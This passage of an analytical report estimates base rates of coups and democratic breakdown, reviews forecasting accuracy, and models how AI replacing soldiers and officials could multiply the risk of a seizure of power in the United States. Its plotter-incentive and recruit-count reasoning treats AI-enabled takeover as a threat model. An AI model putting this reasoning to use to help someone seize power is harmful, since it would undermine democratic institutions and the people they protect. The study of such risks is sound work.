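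With no multiplier, averaging the annual hazards before converting them to a probability gives almost the same result as the correct method, which converts each hazard first and then averages the probabilities. With equal weight on hazards of 0.0004, 0.0007 and 0.006, the five-year probability is 1.17 percent by the correct method and 1.18 percent by the shortcut. At 50 times those hazards, the correct answer is 34 percent and the shortcut gives 45 percent. The shortcut overstates the probability because the highest hazard makes up most of the average hazard, but the probability it implies cannot exceed 100 percent.

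Uncertainty about the multiplier works the same way. If multipliers of 1, 10 and 100 are equally plausible for a hazard of 0.006, the average probability is 41 percent, whereas using the average multiplier of 37 gives 67 percent.

Using only the middle hazard and ignoring the others is the opposite mistake. In the case without a multiplier, the middle value of 0.0007 gives 0.35 percent, less than a third of the correct average. This is the larger error when hazards are small, because a modest chance that the true hazard is high can account for most of the average.

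Even a small chance that a model is wrong can greatly change the final probability. Before the 2020 US election, Przeworski put the probability that either side would refuse to respect the result at 1 in 1.8 million, based on the country's 22 peaceful changes of power, according to Skeptonomics. The sitting president then tried to overturn the result. Suppose a reader had been 99 percent sure of Przeworski's model and had given the remaining 1 percent to a model with a probability of 1 in 20. The average would have been about 1 in 2,000, roughly 900 times higher than Przeworski's estimate, and almost all of it would have come from the second model.

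The average also changes over time. In Downey's second example, half of all tumours have a 1 percent annual chance of turning malignant, the other half have a 3 percent chance, and nobody knows which kind a patient has. The average is 2 percent in the first year, but a tumour that stays benign for that year is slightly more likely to be the safer kind, so the estimate for the second year falls to 1.99 percent. After 20 years, the chance that the tumour is still benign is 68 percent, compared with 67 percent if every tumour had a 2 percent annual chance of turning malignant.

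The effect is much larger when the hazards are far apart. If the three American hazards were 50 times their published values and started with equal weights, two years without a breakdown would lower the weight on the highest from 33 to 22 percent. The estimated risk for the third year would fall even though the country was no safer. The data would look much the same if the hazard really did decline the longer a country went without a breakdown.

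## Does a recent coup, or a long quiet spell, change the risk?

Most studies of coups find *duration dependence*, meaning that the hazard changes with the time since the last event or since the regime began. The hazard of a coup generally falls as years pass without one. A long-run average is therefore likely to be too low just after a coup and too high after a long calm. For example, a forecaster who starts from the world average gives the same hazard to a country that had a coup last year and a country that has had none for two centuries.

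A falling hazard can have two causes. Quiet years might make a country safer, for instance because officers stop expecting one another to join a plot, which is true duration dependence. Alternatively, countries might differ in ways nobody has measured. The fragile ones soon have another coup, so the countries that stay quiet are increasingly the stable ones, as with the safer tumours in Downey's example. Statisticians call this *unobserved heterogeneity*. The distinction matters for forecasting because a new technology might remove one kind of protection and leave the other.

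### The coup trap

The *coup trap* is the pattern that countries with a recent coup are more likely to have another. Coups are concentrated in a few places. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which tabulates Powell and Thyne's data, lists 23 for Bolivia, 20 for Argentina and 17 for Sudan. The fifteen countries with the most coups had 194, about 40 percent of all coups since 1950.

Coups may be concentrated in certain countries because those countries are poor, rather than because one coup makes another more likely. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, tried to separate these explanations with data on 121 countries from 1950 to 1982, allowing for the possibility that coups also cause poverty. Low income greatly raised the risk of a coup, and a past coup raised it further even after they accounted for income. They found little evidence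 that coups slowed income growth, so past coups do not seem to raise the risk mainly by making countries poorer.

A recent coup is more likely to affect the risk through what it teaches potential plotters. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État*, treat a plotter as someone who weighs the rewards of success against the punishment for failure. The chance of success depends on secret coordination among people who are unsure of one another, and a recent coup shows that others have managed it. Lehoucq (2026), in *The Coup Trap in Latin America*, describes an "atmosphere of crisis" in which everyone expects an unpopular president to fall soon. Plotters exploit that expectation, which makes it partly self-fulfilling.

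A failed coup may also make the next one harder. Timoneda and co-authors studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that dictators rapidly concentrated power after surviving an attempt. The attempt reveals who is disloyal and gives the ruler a pretext for acting against them. This brings the country closer to one-person rule, so someone forecasting entrenchment is unlikely to count it as an improvement.

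Evidence from Latin America suggests that the coup trap depends on the political system. Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán (2014), in *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap*, studied eighteen countries over the twentieth century and found that recent coups raised the risk that a president would be overthrown. Where political competition was closed, that risk then declined with time, while under open competition it was much lower on average and stayed roughly level however long a country had gone without a coup. Unlike Londregan and Poole, they found no link between coups and economic development. This may be because incomes vary less within one region than across the world.

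Lehoucq's book extends the record to more than 320 coups between 1900 and 2014, of which slightly under half succeeded. About half a dozen countries escaped the cycle of repeated coups, by two routes. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian coalitions survived attacks on their authority and negotiated an end to the cycle through elections. In Mexico and Nicaragua, rulers purged rivals from the security forces, bought off or exiled their civilian opponents, and built long-lived dictatorships. A long spell without coups can therefore mean either that a country is safe from usurpers or that a usurper is already firmly in power.

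### How models put time into the hazard

In the Weibull model that Treisman used, the hazard is constant with age if the shape parameter p is 1 and falls if p is below 1. At p = 0.5 the hazard is proportional to 1/√t, where t is age in years, so it halves each time the age quadruples, such as from year 1 to year 4 and from year 4 to year 16. With p below 1, most of the fall comes early and the hazard can't rise later.

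Studies of coups more often use a polynomial, with terms for the time since the last coup, its square and its cube, and weights estimated from the data. The hazard can then drop steeply, level off and even rise again. But a cubic curve eventually rises or falls without limit, so it is only usable within the range of the data.

A simple example shows how much the treatment of time can matter. Suppose a country has just had a coup and its hazard is now 10 percent a year, compared with a long-run average of 4 percent. If the hazard h₀ halves every τ years, the cumulative hazard over T years is

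H = h₀ · (τ / ln 2) · (1 − 2^(−T/τ))

With a halving time of five years, H over the first five years is 0.36, which gives a probability of 30 percent.

| Assumption | Next five years | Following five years, if the first five are quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard stays at 10 percent | 39% | 39% |
| Hazard starts at 10 percent and halves every five years | 30% | 17% |
| Long-run average of 4 percent | 18% | 18% |

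The long-run average is badly wrong at first and almost right for the second period. In the formula, the hazard falls towards zero, but a real country's hazard would settle at its own underlying level, so the formula underestimates the risk over a longer horizon.

The halving time is an assumption, though five years is a natural scale. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, which analyses 150 countries over four decades, lists a coup in the past five years among its four strongest predictors. Military influence in government was by far the strongest, more than six times as important as the next variable, so the date of the last coup is a poor substitute for a measure of the army's power.

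If a forecaster accepts Polity's record of a breakdown at the end of 2020 followed by a recovery, the estimate for the American reference case depends on whether the extra risk from a past breakdown fades. Treisman's factor for an earlier breakdown stays constant over time, and applying it gives an annual hazard of 0.0017, or about 0.9 percent over five years. If the extra risk had instead been halving every five years since the end of 2020, the five-year probability would be about 0.4 percent.

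### Do coups cause coups, or do some countries just have more of them?

Gassebner and colleagues ran the broadest test of which factors predict coups. They tested 66 factors proposed in earlier studies, using monthly data from 1952 to 2011 that covered 465 coups in 164 countries. They used *extreme bounds analysis* to address the worry that a researcher can make almost any factor look important by choosing the right control variables. They estimated over three million regressions, trying each factor alongside every combination of up to three others. They counted a factor as robust if at least 90 percent of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on one side of zero.

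Gassebner and colleagues included seven variables common in earlier studies in every regression. One recorded whether the country had had a coup since 1950 or independence, and three formed a cubic in the time since the last one. When they compared countries within the same region, a past coup was among the most robust predictors, with 99.7 percent of the distribution of its estimated coefficient above zero. On average, it added 1.3 percentage points to the monthly probability of an attempt, before adjusting for the time since. That comes to about 15 percent over a year, so the 10 percent in the example above is a realistic starting hazard for a country that has just had a coup.

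They then gave every country its own baseline, known as a *country fixed effect*. This compares Bolivia with itself at other times instead of with its neighbours, which removes the influence of any trait that never changes. The estimated effect of a past coup fell to slightly below zero, with only 68 percent of the distribution on the negative side. At first sight, this supports the view that some countries are coup-prone and that one coup does not make another more likely.

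But the result is weaker than it looks, because the past-coup variable switches on at a country's first recorded coup and never switches off. Within a country, the estimate is based only on comparing the years before that coup with all the years after it, however distant, and countries that never had a coup contribute nothing. Gassebner and colleagues also attribute the result to this lack of variation. The three time-since-coup terms, which do vary, individually failed the robustness threshold but remained jointly significant. Their median joint p-value (the probability of a pattern at least this strong if time since a coup made no difference) was about 3 in a million, but the average was 0.09, so the effect loses significance in some specifications.

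About 14 percent of the coups in their data came in a year when the same country had already had one. If every country had the same 4 percent rate, chance would make that share about 2 percent. Permanent differences between countries would raise it, but for them alone to bring it to 14 percent, the average coup would have to occur in a country that has one roughly every three years. Over the six decades of the data, only Bolivia and Argentina had coups that often. Risk must therefore also rise and fall within countries, though this doesn't show whether one coup triggers the next or a crisis produces several. Government crises were a robust predictor and added about 0.6 percentage points to the monthly risk.

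Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán show that Latin America's competitive regimes were fragile until 1978 and then became much more resilient, mainly because the rate of breakdown fell. Many of them were new democracies that had recently had coups, and the fall came too early for long quiet spells to explain it. It was also too sudden for fixed national traits to explain. Conditions had changed across the region, and a model that used only each country's own history would not have predicted the fall.

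Gassebner and colleagues' findings also bear on the American starting rate. They found that neither income per head nor democracy was a robust predictor of coup attempts, with or without fixed effects. They warn that a factor can fail this strict test and still matter. Every regression already included the country's coup history, so income and democracy could pass only by adding information beyond that history. A forecaster who lowers the American coup hazard for wealth, again for democracy and a third time for its quiet history is probably counting much of the same protection three times.

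### What survival reveals

*An Economic Theory of Leadership Turnover* (Gallego and Pitchik, 2003) presents a formal model in which a dictator's risk falls over time even though staying in office does not make a coup harder. The dictator depends on a small group of "kingmakers", modeled as exporters. Their profits depend on an export price that varies randomly each period, and the dictator can spend money to raise those profits. If the dictator spends too little, the kingmakers stage a coup, hoping that one of them will take over.

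In a coup, the exporters lose their profits for that period and may lose their access to power. When export prices are high, they have a lot to lose, so the dictator can keep them loyal cheaply. When prices are low, their loyalty is expensive, and below some export price it is no longer worth buying and the dictator falls. More talented dictators can provide the same benefits at a lower cost, so they survive deeper slumps. The exporters cannot see talent directly, but they learn something about it when a dictator survives a slump.

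Once we know the worst price slump a dictator has survived, the length of the reign therefore adds no information about the risk. A dictator who has ruled for three years and one who has ruled for thirty face the same risk if the worst slump they have survived is the same. If researchers leave the slump out of the data, long-serving dictators look safer, because more of them have been through a bad one. Gallego and Pitchik add that differences in talent are only one possible source of the pattern.

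Political scientists make a similar distinction in studying *democratic consolidation*, the point at which a democracy is no longer at serious risk of reverting to authoritarian rule. In *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation* (2008), Svolik separates democracies that survive because they are consolidated from those that survive only because circumstances favour them. The two look the same while circumstances are favourable, so Svolik uses a model to infer the difference from the pattern of survivals and failures.

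To see how strong this sorting can be, suppose half of all new democracies are consolidated from the start and never fail, while the other half break down at 5 percent a year. The average hazard for a new democracy is then 2.5 percent, close to the actual rate for democracies since 1999. It falls to 1.3 percent among democracies that last 20 years, 0.4 percent after 50 years and 0.03 percent after a century, even though no individual democracy has become safer. The figure after a century is slightly below Treisman's Polity figure for the United States.

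Svolik's later paper, *Which Democracies Will Last* (2014), uses a *change-point model* to estimate whether and when an individual democracy's risk of breakdown drops by a large and lasting amount. Svolik found such a drop in new democracies' risk of military coups, but not in their risk of takeover by incumbent leaders.

This is a serious problem for any single US hazard rate that falls with the age of the democracy. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the average democracy's 2.4 percent annual hazard, or 1.2 percent, comes from incumbent takeovers, and that age gives no protection against them. On Treisman's estimates, wealth might cut that 1.2 percent to about a third, or 0.4 percent a year. Over five years that is 2 percent, ten times what the Polity hazard gives. Svolik's result concerns new democracies, and an old one may well have courts and parties that restrain a president better.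 But the result is a good reason to apply the discount for a long quiet spell mainly to coups, especially since a head of state is among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled seizure of power.

### What are two quiet centuries worth?

The polynomial models cannot be used to answer this question for the United States. If time is measured in years, as the appendix by Gassebner and colleagues states, their average weight on the cubic term would subtract about 160 from the monthly probability of a coup for a country with 237 quiet years. A probability cannot fall below zero, and a curve fitted to six decades of data was not intended for extrapolation to 237 years.

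Under the sorting model, a fragile democracy would almost certainly have failed within a century. The United States' survival through its first century therefore provides nearly all the evidence that it is consolidated, and the second century adds little. The remaining risk is whatever hazard a consolidated democracy has. The invented example set that hazard at zero, but nobody knows the real figure.

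Gallego and Pitchik's model suggests looking at the worst crises a country has survived instead of how long it has lasted. For American democracy, these would include the Civil War and the Great Depression, when Treisman's models put the risk of breakdown far above today's. Surviving them is good evidence that American democracy could survive another war or slump, but none of them involved an automated army.

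The two explanations for the falling hazard have different implications for an army of machines. If quiet years themselves create the protection, it rests on soldiers' trust in one another's loyalty, which Davidson described in the American military. An army of machines would be a new institution, so its count of quiet years would start at zero even though the US Constitution is more than two centuries old.

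If the quiet years only revealed that the United States was stable all along, the protection lasts as long as the trait behind that stability persists and still lowers the risk. Secure property rights, which Gassebner and colleagues found to be a robust predictor of fewer coups, might survive the automation of the army. So might open political competition, which Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán credit with ending the coup trap. The independence of soldiers and officials would not survive it, so the sorting explanation makes the protection more likely to last but doesn't guarantee it.

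Lehoucq's results include a small precedent for a change in how coups are carried out. His statistical model predicted 80 percent of successful coups in Latin America, though that figure is hard to judge without the number of false alarms. Half of the coups it missed came in the first decades of the twentieth century, when officers revived what he calls the "old technology" of the military coup. The other half came from severe conflicts between presidents and legislatures.

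A forecaster can include this uncertainty in the reference case by taking a weighted average of the probabilities with and without the protection. If the protection holds, the corrected Polity and V-Dem hazards of about 0.0025 a year give a probability of 1.2 percent over five years. If it lapsed completely and the United States faced the average democracy's hazard of 0.024 a year, the probability would be 11 percent. With a 20 percent chance of a complete lapse, the average is 3.3 percent, more than two thirds of which comes from the possibility of a lapse.

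## How well have forecasts built on historical rates done?

Researchers can test how well historical rates work as forecasts by fitting a model to older data and comparing its predictions with what happened later. These out-of-sample tests measure the forecast error in ordinary times, before any adjustment for AI.

To test his survival model, Treisman fitted a reduced version, which used only income per head and state capacity, to data up to 1999. He then calculated each democracy's hazard for every year from 2000 to 2018 and added these up to get the expected number of breakdowns.

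| Dataset | Breakdowns predicted | Breakdowns recorded | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polity | 22 | 22 | 0.76 |
| V-Dem | 19 | 40 | 0.78 |
| Freedom House | 24 | 22 | 0.82 |
| Lexical Index | 30 | 31 | 0.82 |

On three of the datasets, the prediction was almost exact. On V-Dem's definition, more than twice as many democracies failed as the model predicted. If the model had been right and the breakdowns independent, the chance of 40 or more breakdowns would have been about 1 in 50,000, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Luck probably helped produce the exact match on Polity, because 22 breakdowns is consistent with a true expected number anywhere from about 14 to 33.

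The test was also easier than real forecasting. Treisman gave the model countries' actual incomes after 1999, which a forecaster in 1999 could not have known, and he chose the variables already knowing which democracies had failed. When he added economic growth, the previous year's democracy score, years of democracy and past breakdowns to the V-Dem model, its prediction rose from 19 breakdowns to 46, much closer to the 40 recorded. But the same additions made the Polity and Lexical Index models predict too many breakdowns. A forecaster in 1999 would have had little basis for choosing between the two V-Dem forecasts, which differed by a factor of 2.4.

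### Ranking countries and counting events

The last column of the table instead gives the area under the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic), which is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen case that ended in breakdown than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The area measures *discrimination*, the ability to tell risky countries from safe ones. It does not measure *calibration*, which is whether events happen as often as the model predicts, for example in 5 of every 100 country-years to which it gives a 5 percent risk.

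A model can rank countries well by risk but predict the wrong number of breakdowns, or the reverse. Multiplying every predicted hazard by ten would leave the ranking and the area under the curve unchanged, but the model would then predict 220 Polity breakdowns instead of 22. In Treisman's test, the Polity model got the count exactly right but had the lowest ranking score, while the V-Dem model ranked countries slightly better but missed half the breakdowns.

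Only calibration matters when converting a hazard into a probability, because the formula uses the hazard itself, not the country's rank. If the true American hazard is twice the estimate, the true five-year probability is also about twice the estimated one, even if the model ranks every country correctly.

Most published evaluations report rankings. Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019), in *Varieties of Forecasts*, used machine learning to estimate the risk that each of 169 countries would move down V-Dem's four-step scale from liberal democracy to closed autocracy within two years. According to Treisman, they used about 450 variables. Seven electoral democracies failed in 2019 and 2020, and three of them were among the 20 that the forecast had rated most at risk. Picking 20 at random from the roughly 60 electoral democracies would have included two or three of the seven. Treisman's far simpler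 model included four. Four liberal democracies lost that status. The machine-learning forecast had three of them in its top 20, and Treisman's model had all four. These numbers are too small to show which method is better, but the extra variables brought no visible gain.

Machine learning did better in a longer test. V-Dem's *V-Forecast*, the public version of the project, reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 for test forecasts from 2010 to 2019. It also reports that the yearly rate of these downward moves averages around 4 percent but has ranged from about 1.4 to 10 percent. Forecasting the average would have been off by a factor of 2.5 to 3 in the extreme years. Some of this variation is chance, since only a handful of countries move down in most years, and a five-year window would smooth out part of it.

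### Forecasts of coups

Coup models rank countries about as well as breakdown models do, but they raise many more false alarms. *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017) comes from Predictive Heuristics, a forecasting project by the political scientists Andreas Beger and Michael Ward. The project reports that a later version of its model, tested on the years 2010 to 2019, had an area under the ROC curve of 0.81 for coup attempts. The area under the *precision-recall curve*, which roughly averages the share of alarms that prove correct as the model raises more of them, was only 0.047. That is about four times better than guessing, but about 95 percent of alarms were still false. V-Dem's forecasts scored 0.45 on the same measure, eleven times better than guessing. Breakdowns are probably easier to predict because a country's institutions often weaken for years beforehand, while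 coup plotters hide their preparations.

Raw accuracy is even less informative about a coup model. In *Predicting the coups of 2014*, Murphy (2014) quotes the forecaster Jay Ulfelder as saying that the safest bet for almost any country in any year is that no coup attempt will occur. In the 2010s, a model that always predicted no attempt would have been right 98.8 percent of the time.

The project's forecast for 2017 shows that a model can rank countries sensibly but still give poor probabilities. In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) ranked 161 countries, with Burundi first at a 12 percent chance of an attempt. They were fairly confident in the order. They expected about five attempts worldwide but warned that this was probably too high, because the models relied heavily on decades with five to ten attempts a year, and there had been only two to four a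 year since 2001. In the data for the later test, there were 18 country-years with an attempt in the 2010s, or fewer than two a year.

The same forecast gave the United States about a 2 percent chance of a coup attempt in 2017 and ranked it 103rd. Predictive Heuristics traced the figure to infant mortality, which is higher there than in other rich democracies, and noted that the models had no variable for the breaks with American tradition that worried observers at the time. At 2 percent a year, the chance of an attempt within five years is almost 10 percent. If the 102 countries ranked above the United States each had at least that annual risk, they alone would be expected to have at least about two attempts a year, more than the world averaged in that decade.

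The reference case depends entirely on the low-risk end of the scale, where calibration is hardest to check. Forty rich democracies observed for 19 years give 760 country-years. We would expect 0.3 breakdowns at an annual hazard of 0.0004 and 1.5 at 0.002, so a record with none would be unsurprising either way. A model could therefore pass every test described here and still misestimate the American hazard by a factor of five.

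LSE's recent models had the same difficulty. They identified Burkina Faso as high-risk before its 2022 coups but missed the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's government buildings two years later. LSE treats this as a limit on what models of structural conditions can detect. It also describes Haiti's predicted probability of 0.3 in 2024 as relatively low. A real 30 percent chance of a coup would be extraordinarily high, so these outputs are better read as risk scores than as probabilities to put into the formula.

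CoupCast, the best-known public system, left little evidence of how well calibrated it was. It estimated the chance that each national leader would fall to a coup in a given month. *Predicting Regime Change* reports that it combined two kinds of model trained on only about 600 coups, and that it anticipated upheavals in Chad and Mali in 2021. Those two successes are weak evidence of accuracy without knowing how many alarms it raised in total. The director of One Earth Future, the nonprofit that ran it, came to doubt that the forecasts could affect policy. Powell writes in *CoupCast* that the project moved to the University of Central Florida in December 2021 and that a relaunch was planned for spring 2025. The available estimates end in August 2021, before most of the recent wave of coups in Africa.

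### The African coups since 2020

By 2019, African coups had been declining for decades. TRT World's *1950 to 2023* (2023) gives an average of about four a year from 1960 to 2000 and about two a year after that, apparently including failures. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups* (2025) then lists a cluster of eight successful coups between August 2020 and August 2023, in Mali (twice), Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso (twice), Niger and Gabon. The list leaves out Chad, where the army installed the president's son in 2021 after the president died in battle. After Gabon's coup, no others succeeded for more than two years, until Madagascar's government fell in October 2025 and Guinea-Bissau's in November.

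A forecast based on the 2010s would have been too low for the number of successful African coups from 2020 through 2025, but one based on the previous 60 years would have been almost exactly right. On efosong's figures, 29 percent of six-month periods in the 2010s had a successful African coup, which corresponds to about 0.7 coups a year. That rate implies four coups from 2020 through 2025, and there were ten. The same source gives roughly 95 successful coups in the 60 years before 2020, or 1.6 a year, which implies between nine and ten. However, a forecaster using the longer average would not have known that eight of the ten would come within three years.

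Ward and Beger had the opposite problem in 2017, when old data made their forecast too high. In 2020 it was recent data that misled, by making the forecast too low. Neither a long nor a short averaging period is reliably safer, and a forecaster usually learns which was right only afterwards. (Whether the rate has changed for good is a separate question.)

Human forecasters who started from these rates did no better. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will there be a successful coup d'état in Africa* (2024), participants estimated the chance of a successful coup in the next six months. Two participants started from the long-term rate: efosong, who settled on 48 percent, and johnnycaffeine, who wanted to raise the rate because French and European troops had recently withdrawn. The crowd's forecast stood between 41 and 54 percent at the end of each scoring period from September 2024 to March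 2025, and no successful coup followed within six months of any of those dates. The forecast had fallen to 28 percent by the time Madagascar's government was overthrown.

One way to score such forecasts is by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a coup as 1 and no coup as 0, so lower scores are better. Over the eight scoring periods, the crowd scored 0.27. Answering 50 percent every time would have scored 0.25, and keeping to efosong's 48 percent would have scored 0.24. This is weak evidence against the crowd, because the periods overlap so much that they amount to only two or three independent trials. It is consistent with *Expert Political Judgment*, a long study of specialists' predictions. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) cites that study's finding that experts had trouble beating simple extrapolation from base rates when forecasting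 changes of leader.

The attempted coup in Niger in August 2026 again shows that it is easier to forecast where a coup will happen than when. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) attributes it to frontline soldiers' frustration with a junta that had promised security but not delivered it, and describes similar pressures in Mali and Burkina Faso. Any model that uses recent coups would rank all three countries high, but they had also ranked high during the two quiet years.

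### How large an error to expect

Published tests may overstate how accurate forecasting models are. Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019), in *The Future is a Moving Target*, re-examined a well-known model of political instability that its creators had tested on the years 1995 to 2004. The model predicted best in exactly that period and relatively poorly in more recent years, and the Arab uprisings did not fully explain the decline. They found similar problems in models of armed conflict and nonviolent uprisings. Newer work has not yet shown whether more data will help. Djuve, in *Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, presents monthly forecasts of coups and self-coups based on more than 230 years of records and calls the models high-performing, but the conference abstract gives no accuracy scores.

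Differences in how datasets define a coup are another source of error. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coup events, more than twice the roughly 490 in Powell and Thyne's data, partly because it includes conspiracies. For the African question, efosong got about 70 percent from the Cline data, while other participants had reached a base rate of roughly 40 to 50 percent from sources apparently based on Powell and Thyne.

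These tests suggest that the historical rate will usually be right to within a factor of two or three for a large group of countries over five to twenty years. Treisman's V-Dem forecast was too low by a factor of 2.1, and a forecast based on the African rate of the 2010s would have been too low by a factor of 2.4. Ward and Beger's expected total was about 2.8 times the average for its decade. Other forecasts were almost exact, but nobody could have known beforehand which ones would be.

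For the United States alone, a factor of ten in either direction is more realistic, because the tests cover few countries with such low risk. Applied to the corrected hazard of 0.0025 a year, that gives a range of 0.00025 to 0.025. The low end is a little below Treisman's Polity figure, and the high end is about the rate for the average democracy, which is what the American hazard would be if wealth and age gave no protection. Over five years, the probability ranges from 0.1 to 12 percent.

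Averaging over this error also raises the best single estimate. Suppose the true hazard follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.0025 and a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of ten of that median. The average five-year probability is then about 3.0 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for a forecaster who treats 0.0025 as exact. With a factor of three instead of ten, the average would be about 1.5 percent.

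## How much would AI that replaces human helpers multiply the risk?

The estimates for the United States so far, mostly between 1 and 3 percent over five years, assume that anyone who wants to seize power needs help from soldiers and officials. A forecaster can allow for AI that does their work by multiplying the historical hazard by some factor m. Nobody has observed this factor, because no country has had an automated army. But we can split it into parts, work out how large some of them could be, and compare the rest with past cases in which rulers and plotters needed more or less help.

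### What a constant multiplier assumes

A *proportional-hazards model* treats the hazard under a new condition as a fixed multiple of the hazard without it:

h_AI(t) = m · h₀(t)

In Treisman's survival model, doubling a country's income cuts its hazard of democratic breakdown by about a third, whether the democracy is ten years old or a hundred. Applying the same approach to AI would mean assuming that the risk rises by the same factor throughout the window, in every country and for every route to power.

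Treating the multiplier as constant over time introduces little error, because the five-year probability depends only on the cumulative hazard. A multiplier that rises evenly from 1 to 19 over the five years, as automation spreads, gives the same probability as a constant multiplier of 10.

A single factor for every route is harder to defend. Treisman modelled coups and incumbent takeovers separately on the Polity data and found that each earlier breakdown multiplied the hazard of a coup by about 12 but that of an incumbent takeover by 3.5. The effect of AI could differ just as much between the two routes, since a president already commands the army that a plotter would have to win over.

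Measured differences can also disappear when researchers change their definitions. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* (Zhu 2024) used a Cox survival model to compare rulers installed by coups with rulers who had illegitimately extended their own time in office. Rulers installed by coups lasted 5.4 years on average after the event, while those who extended their time in office lasted 10.8, a statistically significant difference. Zhu's later thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, used a revised list of cases and left out tenures under 180 days, and the way a ruler had gained power no longer had a significant effect. There are no recorded cases of AI replacing human helpers, so a multiplier for it has to rest much more on judgment.

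### More attempts, or more success per attempt

The annual hazard of a successful seizure of power is the number of attempts per year, a, times the chance s that an attempt succeeds. If AI multiplies the first by mₐ and the second by mₛ, then

m = mₐ · mₛ

Both parts depend on how a would-be plotter decides. Gassebner and colleagues borrow a rule from the economics of crime, in which a plotter acts if

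p·B + (1 − p)·C > U

Here p is the chance of success, B is the payoff from success, C is the payoff from failure (usually negative, since it may mean prison or death), and U is the value of leaving things as they are. Solving for p gives the lowest chance of success at which an attempt is worthwhile:

p* = (U − C) / (B − C)

Suppose a general values success at 10, failure at −10 and his present comfortable post at 2. He needs a 60 percent chance of success to act. If he valued success at 30 because AI could make his rule almost impossible to end, he would need only a 30 percent chance. AI can thus increase the number of attempts even if it does nothing to help them succeed.

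AI that raises p also leads more people to try. Imagine 1,000 officers in different countries who could plot a coup. Ten of them have a 70 percent chance of success, fifty have a 45 percent chance, and the rest have almost none. If officers try only when their chance is at least 60 percent, ten try and about seven succeed. Suppose AI raises the first group's chance to 80 percent and the second's to 65 percent. Then sixty try and about forty succeed. The number of successful coups rises almost sixfold, even though the share of attempts that succeed falls from 70 to 68 percent.

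So the historical success rate may reflect when plotters think a coup is worth trying more than how hard coups are. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* similarly argues that attempts are rare but about half succeed because nobody stages a coup without some assurance of success.

### How far can success per attempt rise?

An attempt's chance of success cannot exceed 100 percent, so mₛ cannot exceed 1/s. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compiles a new list of military coups from 1950 to 2017 and compares it with earlier ones. The table shows this limit for three of these lists and for Zhu's two counts of *autocoups*, in which leaders extend their own time in office.

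| Record | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Ceiling on mₛ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coups, Powell and Thyne | 475 | 235 | 49% | 2.0 |
| Coups, Albrecht and colleagues | 477 | 229 | 48% | 2.1 |
| Coups, Center for Systemic Peace | 530 | 210 | 40% | 2.5 |
| Autocoups, Zhu's 2024 draft | 106 | 86 | 81% | 1.2 |
| Autocoups, *Leadership Transitions and Survival* | 83 | 64 | 77% | 1.3 |

Worldwide, improving the odds for people who already attempt coups could multiply the hazard of a successful coup by at most 2, or perhaps 2.5. Doing the same for autocoups could raise their hazard by less than a third. A larger multiplier has to come from more attempts, new kinds of perpetrator, or countries where success is now very unlikely. If an attempt now has a 5 percent chance of success, making success certain would multiply the hazard by 20.

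The United States probably belongs in the last group. The thesis finds that all ten leaders who tried to abolish their own term limits succeeded, as did all seven who declared themselves leader for life. Its table lists three attempts to stay in office after losing an election, including President Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 result, and all three failed (the text says one in four succeeded). The thesis attributes such differences to how far a leader already controls the army, the courts and the legislature.

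That case is also the only American one in the thesis. One attempt in the 79 years from 1945 to 2023 is a rate of about 0.013 a year. Dividing the breakdown hazard by this rate gives the implied chance that an attempt succeeds. Treisman's Polity hazard of 0.0004 implies a 3 percent chance, which limits the multiplier to 32 if the number of attempts stays the same. The corrected hazard of 0.0025 implies a 20 percent chance and a limit of 5. One event gives only a rough estimate of the rate, and a democracy can also break down through gradual erosion that no dataset records as an attempt. Still, a multiplier of 50 on the corrected hazard would require at least ten times as many attempts, however capable the AI is.

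### What happened when people needed fewer helpers

The simplest reason to expect more attempts is that a smaller plot is easier to assemble. Suppose each recruit agrees to join and keeps quiet with probability r. A leader who needs eleven recruits, roughly the size of the group in Benin in 2025, gets them all with probability r¹¹. If r is 0.9, that is 31 percent, and a leader who needed nobody would be 3.2 times as likely to reach an attempt. If r is 0.7, the factor is 51, and if r is 0.5, it is about 2,000. Plotters approach people they trust, so r is probably high in recorded plots. It would be much lower for an American general asking colleagues to betray the Constitution. This calculation therefore gives no useful upper limit on mₐ in a country where such plots rarely start.

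Comparing senior and junior plotters gives a rough idea of how much help matters once a coup attempt begins, because a commander whose orders others already follow has fewer people to persuade. Singh sorted plotters by rank into generals, officers from major to colonel, and everyone below. Albrecht and colleagues instead asked whether the leaders belonged to the political elite. By that test, Nasser's 1952 coup in Egypt came from below, and his 1954 coup came from above because he already sat on the ruling junta. Albrecht and colleagues find that coups from above are much more likely to succeed.

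Their totals limit how large that advantage can be. Of the 477 attempts, 191 came from above and 286 from below, and 229 succeeded. Even if every attempt from above succeeded, at least 38 (13 percent) of those from below must have succeeded too. Insiders were therefore at most 7.5 times as likely to succeed, and the true ratio is probably much lower. Insiders also have money, information and legal authority, so only part of the advantage comes from needing fewer willing recruits.

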